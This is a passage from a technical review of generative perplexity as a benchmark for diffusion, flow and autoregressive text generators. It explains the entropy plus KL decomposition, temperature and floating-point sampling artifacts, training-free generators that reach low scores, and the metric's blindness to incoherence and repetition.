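| Gat and colleagues' flow model, 1.7B | 8.9 | 9.7 |
| Savinov and colleagues' model, 1.7B | 10.8 | 15.4 |
| Autoregressive model, 1.7B | 14.3 | 22.3 |

Each Llama ranks its own text first. The tokenizer can't cause this, because both comparisons are within a single column.

The average negative log-probability of a generator's text under the reference model equals the generator's entropy plus the KL divergence from the generator to the reference model. This divergence is zero when the reference model scores its own samples and positive for every other generator, even one that writes better.

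The reference model's own text won't necessarily rank first, since another generator might have a much lower entropy. But if two models, A and B, are sampled without altering their probabilities, they can't each score the other's texts better than their own. To see why, consider how many more nats B assigns on average to A's texts than to its own, and how many more A assigns to B's texts than to its own. When these two differences are added, the entropies cancel, leaving the sum of two KL divergences, which can't be negative. Swapping the roles of reference and contestant therefore won't produce a neutral verdict.

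Kornhardt and colleagues (2026) found the same effect within one family of models. They generated text with all four sizes of GPT-2 and scored it with GPT-2 Large. The small model's text had a perplexity of 12.5, the medium model's 11.4, the large model's 7.5 and the XL model's 8.5. GPT-2 XL has twice as many parameters as GPT-2 Large and predicts human text better, yet its samples score worse. Kornhardt and colleagues conclude that the score rewards imitation of the reference model rather than of real data. (All four figures are well below the 17.1 that Franca and Tong report for human text, so the sampling settings probably favoured likely tokens.)

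The reference model therefore shouldn't be one of the models being compared. Gat and colleagues follow this rule in their summary, where they compare their flow model's perplexity of 9.7 under Llama-3 with Llama-2's 8.3 and leave out Llama-3's own 7.3. A generator that learned from the reference model's output, or that uses the reference model to choose among drafts, would get a similar advantage. A stronger reference model doesn't remove the effect, because its KL divergence from itself is also zero.

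### Text that the reference model predicts poorly

A reference model gives low probability to kinds of writing that were rare in its training data, even when the writing is good. *Evaluation of Language Models in the Medical Context Under Resource-Constrained Settings* (Posada, Rueckert and colleagues, 2024) measures how well 20 autoregressive models predict 57,711 X-ray reports. Doctors wrote the reports, so a high perplexity reflects the model's unfamiliarity with the text. The reports' mean perplexity was 9.1 under Llama-2 7B and 80.3 under BioGPT, a model trained specifically on biomedical text.

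Posada and colleagues call this result paradoxical. One possible explanation is that BioGPT was trained on research abstracts, while hospital reports are written as clipped notes. A reference model can match a text's subject but not its style. Size probably mattered too, since Llama-2 7B has about 20 times as many parameters. The start token also had a large effect. When Posada and colleagues left it out and skipped the first word, BioGPT's perplexity fell to 38.7 and Llama-2's to 8.2.

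The models also fell into two main groups according to which reports they assigned high perplexity, one containing the GPT-2 models and the other the Llama models. Two reference models from the same family are therefore likely to share errors, so reporting perplexity under GPT-2 Large and a Llama model checks a paper's ranking better than reporting it under Llama-2 and Llama-3.

The reference model's training cutoff causes a similar problem. GPT-2's training data ends in 2017 and Llama-3-8B's in March 2023. GPT-2 should give too little probability to accurate, well-written text about later events, because the names and phrases in it are new. Sevriugov and colleagues used GPT-2 to score generators trained on FineFineWeb, a collection of web documents from 2024. A generator that faithfully reproduced the newest pages would score worse than one that wrote only about older subjects.

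The same reasoning applies to dialect and to English written by non-native speakers. Reference models learn mostly from edited standard prose, so they should give lower probability to regional grammar, informal spelling and unusual but correct word choices. A generator that wrote accurate dialogue in a regional dialect would probably score worse than one that wrote the same dialogue in standard English. The penalty will depend on the reference model and the dialect, and a developer can estimate it by scoring human writing of the same kind. If human dialogue in the dialect has a perplexity of 40 and human news text has 15, a generator's 42 on the dialogue is a good result.

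These biases do less harm in the usual benchmark, where every generator is trained on OpenWebText and meant to produce the same mixture of pages. They become serious when the systems are trained on different data or intended for different readers.

### What a stronger reference model repairs

Zhang and colleagues' results on LM1B show that a better reference model can keep generated text from scoring better than human text. They compared six diffusion and flow models at three temperatures. Under GPT-2, four of the six, including CaDDi, had lower perplexity than the human sentences at one or more temperatures. Under Llama-2 7B and Llama-3.2-3B, none did at any temperature. CaDDi's lowest perplexity was 27.8 under Llama-2, compared with 23.0 for the human sentences, and 44.5 under Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 42.2.

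CaDDi and Gat and colleagues' method also scored much closer together under the Llama models than under GPT-2. At a temperature of 1, CaDDi's perplexity under GPT-2 was 139.8, against 182.2 for the other method. CaDDi was ahead by less than 2% under Llama-2 and behind by 1% under Llama-3.2-3B, so its large lead under GPT-2 may have come mostly from GPT-2's errors.

A reference model that predicts human writing better reduces only the error term in the formula at the start of this section. That term shrinks for every generator, so text gains less from merely matching the reference model's biases. The other term, the average negative log-probability under the true distribution of human writing, would remain even with a perfect reference model. It is lowest for a generator that always writes the single most probable text. Franca and Tong prove the same result for any reference model, so replacing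 GPT-2 Large with Llama-3-8B changes which text is most probable, but a generator still gets the best score by repeating that text.

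## Why less varied output scores better

A generator can score better by repeating one text because generative perplexity combines how varied the generator's output is with how far that output is from the reference model. Lowering either one can improve the score.

### Entropy plus KL divergence

As before, G is the distribution of the generator's texts, R is the reference model and L is the length in tokens. The score starts from the average of −log R(x) over the texts x that the generator writes. Adding and subtracting log G(x), the generator's own log-probability for the text, splits that average in two:

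E[−log R(x)] = E[−log G(x)] + E[log G(x) − log R(x)]

The first term on the right is the generator's entropy, H(G). It is zero if the generator always writes the same text, and it grows as the generator spreads its probability over more texts. The second term is the KL divergence from the generator to the reference model, KL(G‖R). The left side is L times the logarithm of generative perplexity, so

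L × ln(generative perplexity) = H(G) + KL(G‖R)

Scoring the samples gives only the total. Validation perplexity has the same form, with human writing P in the generator's place:

L × ln(validation perplexity) = H(P) + KL(P‖R)

When models are scored by their perplexity on human text, the entropy is that of the human text and is the same for every model, whereas in generative perplexity it is the entropy of the system under test. Franca and Tong identify this as the basic difference between the two measures.

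If generator A has a perplexity of 40 and generator B has 50, their cross-entropies are 3.69 and 3.91 nats per token. If their entropies are 3.2 and 3.6 nats per token, subtracting these gives KL divergences of 0.49 and 0.31. A has the better score, although B is closer to the reference model. Pynadath and colleagues point out that the exponential in perplexity magnifies such differences. At a fixed KL divergence, lowering the entropy by 0.1 nats per token lowers perplexity by about 10%, and lowering it by 0.3 nats lowers perplexity by 26%.

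### The best possible score

Let x* be the text to which the reference model R gives the highest probability. No text has a lower −log R(x) than x*, so no generator can get a better average score than one that always writes x*. A perfect copy of R also writes other texts, so it scores worse, unless all the texts it can write are equally likely.

A small example shows the size of the effect. A reference model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the only three possible texts, each one token long.

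| Generator | Probabilities of the three texts | Entropy | KL divergence | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal chances | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.07 | 3.22 |
| Copy of the reference model | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.03 | 0 | 2.80 |
| Sharpened copy | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 2.49 |
| Always the likeliest text | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 2.00 |

The generator with the best perplexity has the largest KL divergence of the four, but its entropy is so low that the sum of the two is still the lowest.

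Even slight collapse improves the score. Franca and Tong consider a generator that copies the reference model most of the time and writes x* the rest of the time. The logarithm of its perplexity falls linearly as the share of x* grows. In the three-text example, a generator that copies the reference model half of the time and writes x* the other half has a perplexity of 2.37.

### Kinds of text that the generator never writes

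The KL term does not prevent the generator from leaving out whole kinds of text, because KL(G‖R) is an average over the generator's own texts. If the generator never writes a recipe, no recipe enters the average. Validation perplexity uses the opposite direction, an average over human texts, so each recipe in the test set greatly raises the perplexity of a model that gives recipes almost no probability.

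Suppose that half of all human pages are news and half are recipes, and that a perfect reference model gives them perplexities of 15 and 25. A generator that writes both in the right proportion scores 19.4, the geometric mean. A generator that writes only news scores 15. Its KL divergence from the human distribution is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per text. Over 1,024 tokens, this raises the perplexity by less than a tenth of a percent, far less than leaving out the harder recipes lowers it.

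A generator can lose most of its coverage without changing its score. Suppose it writes only a random thousandth of the texts the reference model can write, in the same relative proportions. Its KL divergence from the reference model is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and its entropy is lower than the reference model's by about the same amount. The score depends on the sum of the two, so it barely changes. For comparison, a 1,024-token page of human text with a perplexity of 17.1 has a total negative log-likelihood of about 2,900 nats.

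### Unigram entropy as a check

If researchers knew H(G), they could subtract it and report the KL divergence alone. The score would then no longer reward collapse, but it still wouldn't detect missing kinds of text. Franca and Tong explain why researchers can't estimate H(G) from a benchmark sample. In a set of 1,024 generated texts, nearly all are different, so the simplest estimate is about ln 1,024, or 6.9 nats, whether the generator can write thousands of texts or billions.

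Papers report unigram entropy instead. For each text, researchers count how often each token w occurs, divide by the length to get a share p(w), and compute

−Σ p(w) ln p(w)

They then average the result over all the texts. A text that repeats one token has a unigram entropy of 0, and a text of 1,024 different tokens has an entropy of 6.93 nats. Pynadath and colleagues measured the human pages in the OpenWebText validation set and found most of them between 5.2 and 5.7 nats, with a mean of 5.43. A text that used 228 different tokens equally often would have about that mean entropy.

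This range applies only to long passages. The entropy of a 128-token text cannot exceed 4.85 nats, and the human texts from LM1B in Franca and Tong's benchmark average 4.33. The units also vary. The 7.7 that Gat and colleagues give for human text is probably in bits, which makes it 5.3 nats. They found that text with an entropy of 6 or more, about 4.2 nats, was usually diverse. Nearly all human pages score far above that, so this threshold detects only severe repetition.

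Unigram entropy catches a text that repeats itself, but not a generator that writes the same varied text every time.

### Temperature

The easiest way to lower a generator's entropy is to lower its temperature. At temperature τ, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. The sharpened copy in the table above is the reference model at a temperature of 0.5.

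Pynadath and colleagues published an interactive version of their work that shows how much this matters for real models. It covers MDLM, Duo and CANDI, their own model, which mixes discrete and continuous diffusion. At 128 sampling steps, the models had these perplexities at two settings each:

| Model | Perplexity at a unigram entropy of 5.43 | Perplexity at a lower entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
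| Duo | 57.3 | 27.4 (at 4.83) |
| MDLM | 60.6 | 43.8 (at 5.30) |
| CANDI | 67.0 | 44.8 (at 5.25) |

MDLM's perplexity falls by 28% without retraining, while its unigram entropy changes by only 0.13 nats and stays within the human range. CANDI has the worst perplexity of the three models when their entropies are equal, but at its lower setting it beats the other two at 5.43. Most readers would see nothing wrong with that comparison, even if a paper reported the entropies alongside it.

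### Low-precision sampling

A generator can also behave as if its temperature were lower than the value set. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) traced one such case to rounding in the code that draws random tokens (*Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*).

The code uses a method called the Gumbel-max trick:

1. For each possible token, draw a random number u between 0 and 1.
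2. Compute g = −log(−log u).
3. Add g to the logarithm of the token's probability.
4. Choose the token with the largest sum.

With exact arithmetic, this chooses each token with the right probability. An unlikely token can win only if its g is very large, which requires a u extremely close to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest available u is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, so g can't exceed about 16.6. In 64-bit arithmetic, the limit is about 36.7.

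Zheng and colleagues found no notable problem at 32 bits when a model chooses one token at a time. The problem occurs with the usual sampler for masked models, which also lets each blank stay blank at every step. When a run has many steps, staying blank is by far the most likely option. Early in a run of 1,000 steps, a blank has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being filled at each step. A token with a model probability of 1 in 10,000 therefore has about a 1 in 10 million chance of being chosen at that step, and the limit on g starts to matter.

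Zheng and colleagues derived an exact formula for the distorted probabilities. When a position is nearly certain to stay blank, the formula multiplies a token's chance p by about exp(−6 × 10⁻⁸ / p). The token in this example keeps 55% of its correct chance. In a run of 10,000 steps it would keep 0.3%, while a token with a model probability of 1 in 10 would keep more than 99%. Likely tokens gain at the expense of unlikely ones, as they do at a lower temperature, and the effect grows with the number of steps. The limit also changes the order in which blanks fill, because a blank loses more of its chance to be filled when the model spreads its probability over many rare tokens.

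This explains an apparent advantage of diffusion models. With the original code, masked models scored better than an autoregressive model of the same design from around 2,000 steps, and their perplexity fell below 15 as the number of steps approached 50,000. That is lower than the perplexity of human text, even though one of the passages consisted largely of the word "lane".

To test the explanation, Zheng and colleagues changed only the sampling code and generated 8 texts with 2,048 steps for each version:

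| Sampling code | Unigram entropy | Generative perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64-bit | 5.66 | 126.1 |
| 32-bit | 5.17 | 31.2 |
| 64-bit with the 32-bit limit added | 5.12 | 28.6 |

Eight texts is a very small sample, but a fourfold difference is unlikely to be chance, and the last row isolates the limit on g as the cause. In a larger comparison at 64 bits, the masked models had perplexities of around 100 and the autoregressive model was below 40, all with unigram entropies between 5.6 and 5.7. Zheng and colleagues then deliberately lowered the masked models' temperature from 1.0 to 0.8. Perplexity and entropy fell together, much as they had with the faulty code, and the masked models still had much higher perplexity than the autoregressive model at matched entropy.

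Gat and colleagues' rerun in double (64-bit) precision shows how much the rounding had helped diffusion and flow models against the autoregressive one. These are the perplexities under GPT-2 at 1,024 steps:

| Model | Ordinary precision | Double precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gat and colleagues' better flow model | 28.1 | 95.8 |
| SEDD | 40.5 | 109.5 |
| Campbell and colleagues | 43.0 | 103.4 |
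| Autoregressive model | 45.3 | 45.3 |

All three non-autoregressive models beat the autoregressive one in ordinary precision, but in double precision they have more than twice its perplexity. The flow model's lead over SEDD shrinks from 31% to 13% in double precision. Going from 256 to 1,024 steps lowered the flow model's perplexity from 47.7 to 28.1 in ordinary precision but only from 99.2 to 95.8 in double precision, so most of the benefit of extra steps came from the rounding. Gat and colleagues put the ordinary-precision figures in the body of the paper and the double-precision ones in an appendix.

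The 1.7-billion-parameter flow model from Gat and colleagues scored far better than an autoregressive model of the same size, but it also had a lower unigram entropy, 6.7 against 7.2 (probably in bits). The researchers tuned the sampling of their large flow models, including a temperature that fell during generation, so some of the lead may come from the settings.

### Small temperature changes that reverse a ranking

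Once the code is correct, temperature remains a free choice. Pynadath and colleagues gave MDLM, Duo and CANDI three combinations of temperatures and got a completely different ranking from each. The table lists the temperatures, with the unigram entropy at 64 steps in brackets:

| Combination | MDLM | Duo | CANDI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.925 (5.42) | 1.0 (5.57) | 0.875 (5.33) |
| 2 | 1.0 (5.69) | 0.9 (5.28) | 0.925 (5.58) |
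| 3 | 0.9 (5.32) | 1.0 (5.57) | 0.95 (5.62) |

In each combination, a different model has the lowest temperature and entropy, which gives that model an advantage. All nine entropies in the table are in the human range, so a reader checking them for signs of repetition would find none.

Pynadath and colleagues describe the entropies as within about 0.3 nats of each other, which is roughly true of combinations 1 and 3. In combination 2, however, Duo's entropy at 8 steps is 5.07 and MDLM's is 5.89, a gap of 0.82 nats, and both are outside the human range. The reversal between combinations 1 and 3 is therefore the better evidence that ordinary-looking settings can determine a ranking.

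A single perplexity and unigram entropy for each model are enough to compare two models only when one has both the lower perplexity and the higher entropy. That model must have the lower KL divergence if the unigram entropies rank the true entropies correctly. More often, one model has the lower perplexity and the other has the higher entropy, and then either could be closer to the reference model.

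### Generative frontiers

Pynadath and colleagues solve this by comparing curves. For each model, they generate a batch of texts at each of several temperatures, compute each batch's perplexity and unigram entropy, and plot the batch as a point with entropy on one axis and perplexity on the other. The line through a model's points is its generative frontier. Changing the temperature moves the model along this line, so the three contradictory rankings come from different points on the same three lines.

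Two models can then be compared at the same entropy, where the one with the lower perplexity has the lower KL divergence, or at the same perplexity, where the one with the higher entropy does. A model whose line lies below another's at every entropy is closer to the reference model throughout. NVIDIA, where most of Zheng's co-authors worked, also recommends this kind of trade-off curve in its summary of their research.

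Pynadath and colleagues suggest comparing models at entropies typical of human pages, between 5.37 and 5.55 nats (the middle half of the pages) or more loosely between 5.21 and 5.66. At 5.43 nats, Duo had the lowest perplexity. They also compared the models at a perplexity of 17.54, the validation perplexity of a small autoregressive model, and there CANDI had the highest entropy. The curves cross, so neither model is better throughout. The comparison at 17.54 deserves less weight because Duo's perplexity is still 27.4 at an entropy of 4.83, so it presumably reaches 17.54 only with text much more repetitive than ordinary human pages.

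The method depends on three assumptions:

1. The reference model is a good stand-in for human writing.
2. Generative perplexity puts generators in the same order as their true cross-entropy with the reference model.
3. Unigram entropy puts generators in the same order as their true entropy.

The second is fairly safe if the sample is large enough and the researcher averages logarithms before exponentiating.

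The third is the most doubtful. Pynadath and colleagues argue that unigram entropy approximates the average entropy at each position, which sets an upper limit on the true entropy per token. But a generator with a higher limit can still have lower true entropy. Substituting unigram entropy into the identity also doesn't give a valid KL divergence. Duo's perplexity of 57.3 is 4.05 nats per token, and subtracting its unigram entropy of 5.43 would give a negative divergence, which is impossible. Real text has much less entropy per token than its token frequencies suggest, because earlier words make the next one easier to predict.

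A frontier also can't show which kinds of text are missing, since it ranks models by KL(G‖R).

Researchers have begun to plot perplexity against entropy, though not always with a temperature sweep. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unifusion*, turned GPT-2 into a uniform-state diffusion model and tracked both measures from 16 to 256 sampling steps. Their small model's perplexity fell from 143.9 to 97.8 while its unigram entropy rose slightly, from 5.25 to 5.26 nats, so the improvement did not come from more repetitive text. In the samples they print from both ends of the plot, a version of SEDD with a perplexity of 60.0 and an entropy of 5.01 produced a string of times and numbers. DiffuGPT, another model adapted from GPT-2, had an entropy of 5.51 but a perplexity of 494.5, and its text was close to random, which shows that high unigram entropy can come from noise as well as variety.

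Their main claim is that no model of the same size beat theirs on both measures at once. This is weaker than showing a lower frontier, because the same is true of whichever model has the lowest perplexity in a comparison, however repetitive its text is.

Pynadath and colleagues also compared the frontiers of MDLM, Duo and CANDI models trained for 50,000 steps with those of versions trained for 1,000,000. They found that the frontiers nearly coincided for all three models, and they suggest that researchers can judge a new method after the shorter run, which would save 95% of the training steps. But longer training usually improves performance on practical tasks, so the match may also mean that perplexity and unigram entropy don't capture some of what the extra training adds. Pynadath and colleagues leave open whether the match comes from the measure or from the small size of the models.

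## Low perplexity without coherence

Perplexity and unigram entropy can both miss incoherence, where parts of a text don't fit together or contradict each other. Unigram entropy ignores word order. Perplexity depends on word order, but it averages over every token, and most tokens are easy or hard to predict for reasons that have little to do with whether the whole passage makes sense.

### The cost of one contradiction

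Suppose Mary is a vegetarian at the start of a 1,000-token story and orders a cheeseburger near the end. If the contradiction adds 8 nats to the total negative log-probability, the average rises by 0.008 nats per token, which raises the perplexity by 0.8%, for example from 20 to 20.16.

The example comes from *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025), which reports increases of about this size. The study used pairs of short stories from research on human reading. The two versions of each story differed in one passage, and a later sentence fitted one version and contradicted the other. The chat version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the later sentence a perplexity of 6.5 when a character acted in keeping with an established trait and 11.3 when the character acted against it. The difference is about 0.55 nats per token, or 8 nats for a sentence of 15 tokens. Across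 six models and two kinds of contradiction, the sentence's perplexity was 1.5 to 2.2 times as high in the contradictory version.

That signal is easy to see only for someone who already knows which sentence to look at. A 0.8% increase in a benchmark score would be smaller than the sampling error, which was about ±2.5% for Chen and colleagues' 1,024 texts.

Lowering the temperature cut MDLM's perplexity by 28%, which reduces the total negative log-likelihood of a 1,024-token text by about 330 nats. A text could then contain about 40 contradictions that each add 8 nats before its perplexity returned to the old value.

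Long machine-written texts often have low perplexity but lack coherence. *Lost in Stories* (2026), a study of consistency in long generated stories, lists errors in factual details and in timeline and plot logic as the main kinds. A wrong date or a character in two places at once may involve only a few tokens out of thousands.

A contradiction also lowers token probabilities mainly where it first appears, because the reference model predicts each later token from all the text before it, including the contradiction. If Mary goes on eating burgers for the rest of the story, those sentences are no longer surprising.

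Even a large penalty would be hard to interpret, because an unexpected but sensible event lowers the probability just as a mistake does. De Langis and colleagues point out that unexpected events are often what makes a story good. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) gives an example in which OLMo2-13B scored a few short continuations. A continuation made up of repetitions and one with simple words and sentences had the lowest perplexities. A well-formed continuation that used "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest.

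### Planted errors

Perplexity does respond to incoherence when there is enough of it. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) damaged 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 256 tokens by dropping words, swapping neighbouring words, removing articles, negating sentences, exchanging names, reordering sentences and replacing some sentences with irrelevant ones. A sound measure should get worse with each kind of damage, and worse still as the damage increases. GPT-2 Large's perplexity passed all of these tests, although cutting off the end of a text raised it only slightly.

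These tests are easier than a benchmark. Each one compares a set of texts with damaged copies, so topic, style and difficulty stay the same, and any rise in average perplexity is enough to pass. The damage was also heavy, as He et al. aimed for each step to change at least about 5% of the text, or 13 tokens in 256. In a benchmark, the generators write different texts, and an error may involve one token in a thousand.

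Perplexity failed when the damaged text was easy to predict. Adding copies of the last four tokens to a passage lowered the score, much as Wang and colleagues found. He and colleagues also built texts with no meaning at all. They collected the most frequent short phrases in the corpus, drew from them at random and strung them together up to 256 tokens. One such text contains the words "in the middle of the site of the the course of". The human passages had a perplexity of 25.6, and most of the random strings scored better:

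| Phrases to draw from | Four-token phrases | Three-token phrases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 most frequent | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| 50 most frequent | 11.6 | 19.9 |
| 100 most frequent | 18.2 | 27.4 |

He and colleagues plotted the probability of each token to find out why. The probability tended to be low at the start of a phrase and high at the end. For instance, "of" is easy to guess after "in the middle". The phrases being unrelated therefore matters only at the first token or two of each one, and the remaining tokens bring the perplexity back down. Longer phrases lower it further because they have more of these easy tokens. Drawing from fewer phrases also lowers it, because the same ones soon repeat.

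### Four generators that need no training

Franca and Tong tested whether meaningless text could also compete with trained models on the benchmarks that diffusion papers use. They built four generators from counts of tokens and phrases in the training corpus. None of the four has any learned parameters, and none uses the reference model:

- **Independent draws** takes the k commonest tokens and picks one at random for each position, according to their frequencies.
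- **Mirror** fills the first half of the text with independent draws and then copies that half into the second.
- **Periodic** lists the k commonest tokens in order of frequency and cycles through the list until the text is full. Every text it writes is the same.
- **Phrase bank** strings together five-token phrases, drawn at random from the most frequent ones in the corpus.

The OpenWebText version of Periodic begins ", the. to of and a in". The table gives the perplexities under GPT-2 Large, with the unigram entropies in brackets. The token and phrase lists differ in size between the two corpora.

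| Text | OpenWebText | LM1B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 17.1 (5.48) | 56.9 (4.33) |
| Best-scoring trained model | 19.3 (5.39) | 72.1 (4.19) |
| Periodic | 19.6 (5.93) | 29.4 (4.16) |
| Mirror | 40.8 (5.20) | 62.0 (3.84) |
| Phrase bank | 60.7 (4.63) | 79.4 (4.04) |
| Independent draws | 99.9 (3.78) | 75.0 (2.99) |

On OpenWebText, Periodic with 400 tokens has lower perplexity than 11 of the 12 trained models, including Plaid, a 1.3-billion-parameter continuous diffusion model with a perplexity of 20.7. Mirror beats seven of the trained models and Phrase bank beats five. On LM1B, Periodic with 64 tokens has about half the perplexity of human text. Periodic and Mirror also beat every trained model on LM1B. The other two generators beat all of them except FMLM, a flow model, at its 32-step setting.

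On OpenWebText, independent draws from 64 tokens have lower perplexity than two of the trained models, including MDLM, whose perplexity is 110.5. An MDLM sample that Franca and Tong print includes the words "In the poem Miss de Beloyala, Florence blames Josephia", which are at least recognisable as a sentence. A sample of the independent draws begins "to with of to in at". GPT-2 Large probably assigns low probability to MDLM's invented names and higher probability to common tokens, even in a meaningless order.

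The usual entropy check catches only some of this. *RangeSWA* (2026), a paper on generating longer texts with diffusion models, marks results as low in diversity when their unigram entropy is below 5. On OpenWebText, that threshold would catch Phrase bank and Independent draws but not Periodic or Mirror. Periodic has higher entropy than human text because it uses all 400 tokens about equally often, whereas human text repeats common words such as "the".

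### Where the low scores come from

Periodic's perplexity of 19.6 is 2.98 nats per token, or about 3,050 nats for 1,024 tokens. The cycle starts again after 400 tokens, so the reference model can copy the remaining 624 from earlier in the text. If those 624 tokens add almost nothing to the total, the first 400 average about 7.6 nats each, a perplexity of about 2,000. GPT-2 Large therefore predicts the word list very badly the first time, but the repeated tokens lower the average.

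A generator that fills L positions with a cycle of k tokens has a perplexity of roughly

exp(c × k / L)

where c is the average cost of a token in the first pass. With c at 7.6 and k at 400, a text cut off after 512 tokens instead of 1,024 would have a perplexity of about 380. The opening would be exactly the same word list, but the reference model would have fewer copies to average it with.

The LM1B result has the same explanation. Periodic repeats its 64 tokens to fill 128 positions, so the second half of the text is a copy, and the loss on the first half is about 6.8 nats per token. Half of a Mirror text is always a copy. If the copy adds no loss, the perplexity of the whole text is the square root of the perplexity of its first half. Mirror's perplexity of 40.8 on OpenWebText therefore implies a perplexity of about 1,700 for the random first half.

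Independent draws contain no such copying and score well only because they come from such a narrow distribution. Their unigram entropy is 3.78 nats, so even a model that predicted the exact token frequencies would have a perplexity of about 44. GPT-2 Large's perplexity of 99.9 corresponds to only 0.8 nats per token more.

Franca and Tong's phrase bank has a perplexity of 60.7 on OpenWebText, well above that of human text, while He and colleagues' random four-token phrases score far below human text. The number of phrases probably explains most of the difference. Franca and Tong drew from 5,000 phrases, so each new one was much harder to predict, and their generator rarely repeated a phrase.

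### A whole range of settings

Franca and Tong fixed the settings of the four generators before running the benchmark, then repeated the scoring with many other list sizes. The trained models have entropies of 5.18 to 5.64 nats on OpenWebText. Periodic generators with entropies in that range had perplexities between 4.73 and 7.14, far below the 17.1 of human text. The main table therefore uses one of the weaker settings.

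A cycle of k tokens has an entropy of about ln k, so the cycles in this range were roughly 180 to 280 tokens long. The formula above gives a perplexity of about 4.4 for a cycle of 200 tokens and about 6.4 for a cycle of 250, close to the measured values. Shortening the cycle lowers both perplexity and entropy, but entropy falls slowly. Halving the cycle from 400 tokens to 200 lowers the entropy by only 0.7 nats, while the perplexity falls to about a quarter of its value.

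### Trained models and the same scores

The experiment shows that nonsense can reach a low perplexity at an ordinary unigram entropy. It doesn't show that trained models get their scores this way, and the evidence suggests that most of them don't. Franca and Tong ranked the 12 trained OpenWebText models by perplexity and by the verdicts of Nemotron, a large language model used as a judge. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation fell to 0.46 when they included the four untrained generators.

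Franca and Tong explain that, when text isn't degenerate, a higher probability generally goes with grammatical fluency. Fluent text can still make little sense. ELF-M, a continuous model, has a perplexity of 22.0, not far above human text. In a randomly chosen sample of its output that Franca and Tong print, a news report about fires, a deputy mayor describes people who "were injured in the fires and were not arrested". A transport official then explains that "it's OK for people to be in neighbourhoods or in some streets". The grammar is sound and the subject stays the same throughout. Each phrase is common in news reports, so a reference model is unlikely to give these sentences a low probability. One sample can't show how often this happens, but this text would probably score well under any measure that scores each word mostly from the few words before it.

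### Text that depends on distant words

A language model can often predict the next token from only the few dozen before it. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Short-Context Dominance* with three models, including LLaMA-3-8B, on stories, news, Wikipedia articles, government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. They kept only the positions where the model predicted the next token correctly and by a clear margin. At each one, they showed the model only the last 32 tokens, then added earlier ones until it made the same prediction again. In 75–80% of cases, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough, even in documents of about 7,000 tokens.

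Vakilian and colleagues conclude that perplexity is skewed towards short-range dependencies and can obscure progress on long-range ones. Their figure probably overstates the skew somewhat, because it leaves out the tokens that the model couldn't predict. When they required the model's whole probability distribution to stay nearly the same, instead of just its top choice, more tokens needed a longer context, though short contexts were still enough for many.

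A generator can ignore everything more than a paragraph back with little effect on its generative perplexity. Suppose 1 token in 100 depends on distant text, and the generator gets all of these wrong, adding 4 nats to the negative log-likelihood of each. Its perplexity rises by only 4%.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites three studies in which long-context models' validation perplexity on long texts did not match how well they understood those texts. It also describes LongPPL, a remedy by Fang and colleagues that computes perplexity only on the tokens that depend on distant context.

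*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to compute LongPPL. Llama-3.1-8B predicts every token of a human document twice, once with the full text before it and once with only a local chunk of 4,000 tokens. The procedure keeps a token if its negative log-probability is below 2 nats with the full text and rises by more than 2 nats with only the chunk. LongPPL is the perplexity of the model under test on these tokens alone. According to the survey, LongPPL matches performance on long-context tasks well.

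LongPPL can't simply replace generative perplexity, because it needs a text in which later tokens depend on earlier ones. A generator that wanders from topic to topic would produce few such tokens, and the average over them would not show how few there were. The proportion of these tokens in the text might be more informative.

A simpler method uses the probabilities already computed for generative perplexity. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) scores generated text with Llama-2 7B and plots token perplexity against the number of preceding tokens. For human text from OpenWebText, the curve keeps falling slowly as the context grows, because even distant words help a little with prediction. The curves for generated text start close to the human one, then level off where additional context no longer helps the reference model. The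 point where a curve flattens gives a rough length over which the generator stays coherent.

Periodic would also stand out on such a curve, because its perplexity should be in the thousands for the first 400 tokens and then drop almost to 1, which no human text does. A curve that falls well below the human one is therefore as much a warning sign as one that flattens too early.

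## Repetition and sameness across samples

Periodic has two faults, and a check for one can miss the other. Each of its texts repeats itself, and all of its texts are the same. Repetition inside a text lowers generative perplexity directly, because a reference model predicts repeated passages well. Sameness between texts has no direct effect, because the reference model scores each text separately, but it allows a generator to fill its whole output with one easily predicted text.

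### How a model predicts a repeated passage

GPT-2 and most other language models are transformers, networks that rely heavily on components called attention heads. An attention head lets the computation at one token draw on information from earlier tokens. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) traces how two heads complete a pattern in the sequence "a b c a b":

1. A head in an early layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it, so "c" now carries the label "preceded by b".
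2. At the second "b", a head in a later layer compares the current token with these labels and finds its match at "c".
3. The later head raises the probability that "c" comes next.

The later head is called an induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) stress in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the procedure works for any tokens, including random ones. In every model they studied with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, during a short phase in which the model also became much better at using earlier text. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of that ability. For large models, the evidence that the heads support this ability is only correlational.

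Learning to copy helps a model predict its training text. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60% of the tokens in a popular training set of web pages appear earlier in the same 4,000-token context.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how strong the effect is. They trained a transformer about the size of GPT-2 Large on Wikipedia text. They then fed it 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeating each one 100 times in a row. At the first repeat, more than 90% of the tokens had a higher probability than before. The probabilities kept rising with more repeats until they levelled off, and they rose fastest for sentences with a high initial probability.

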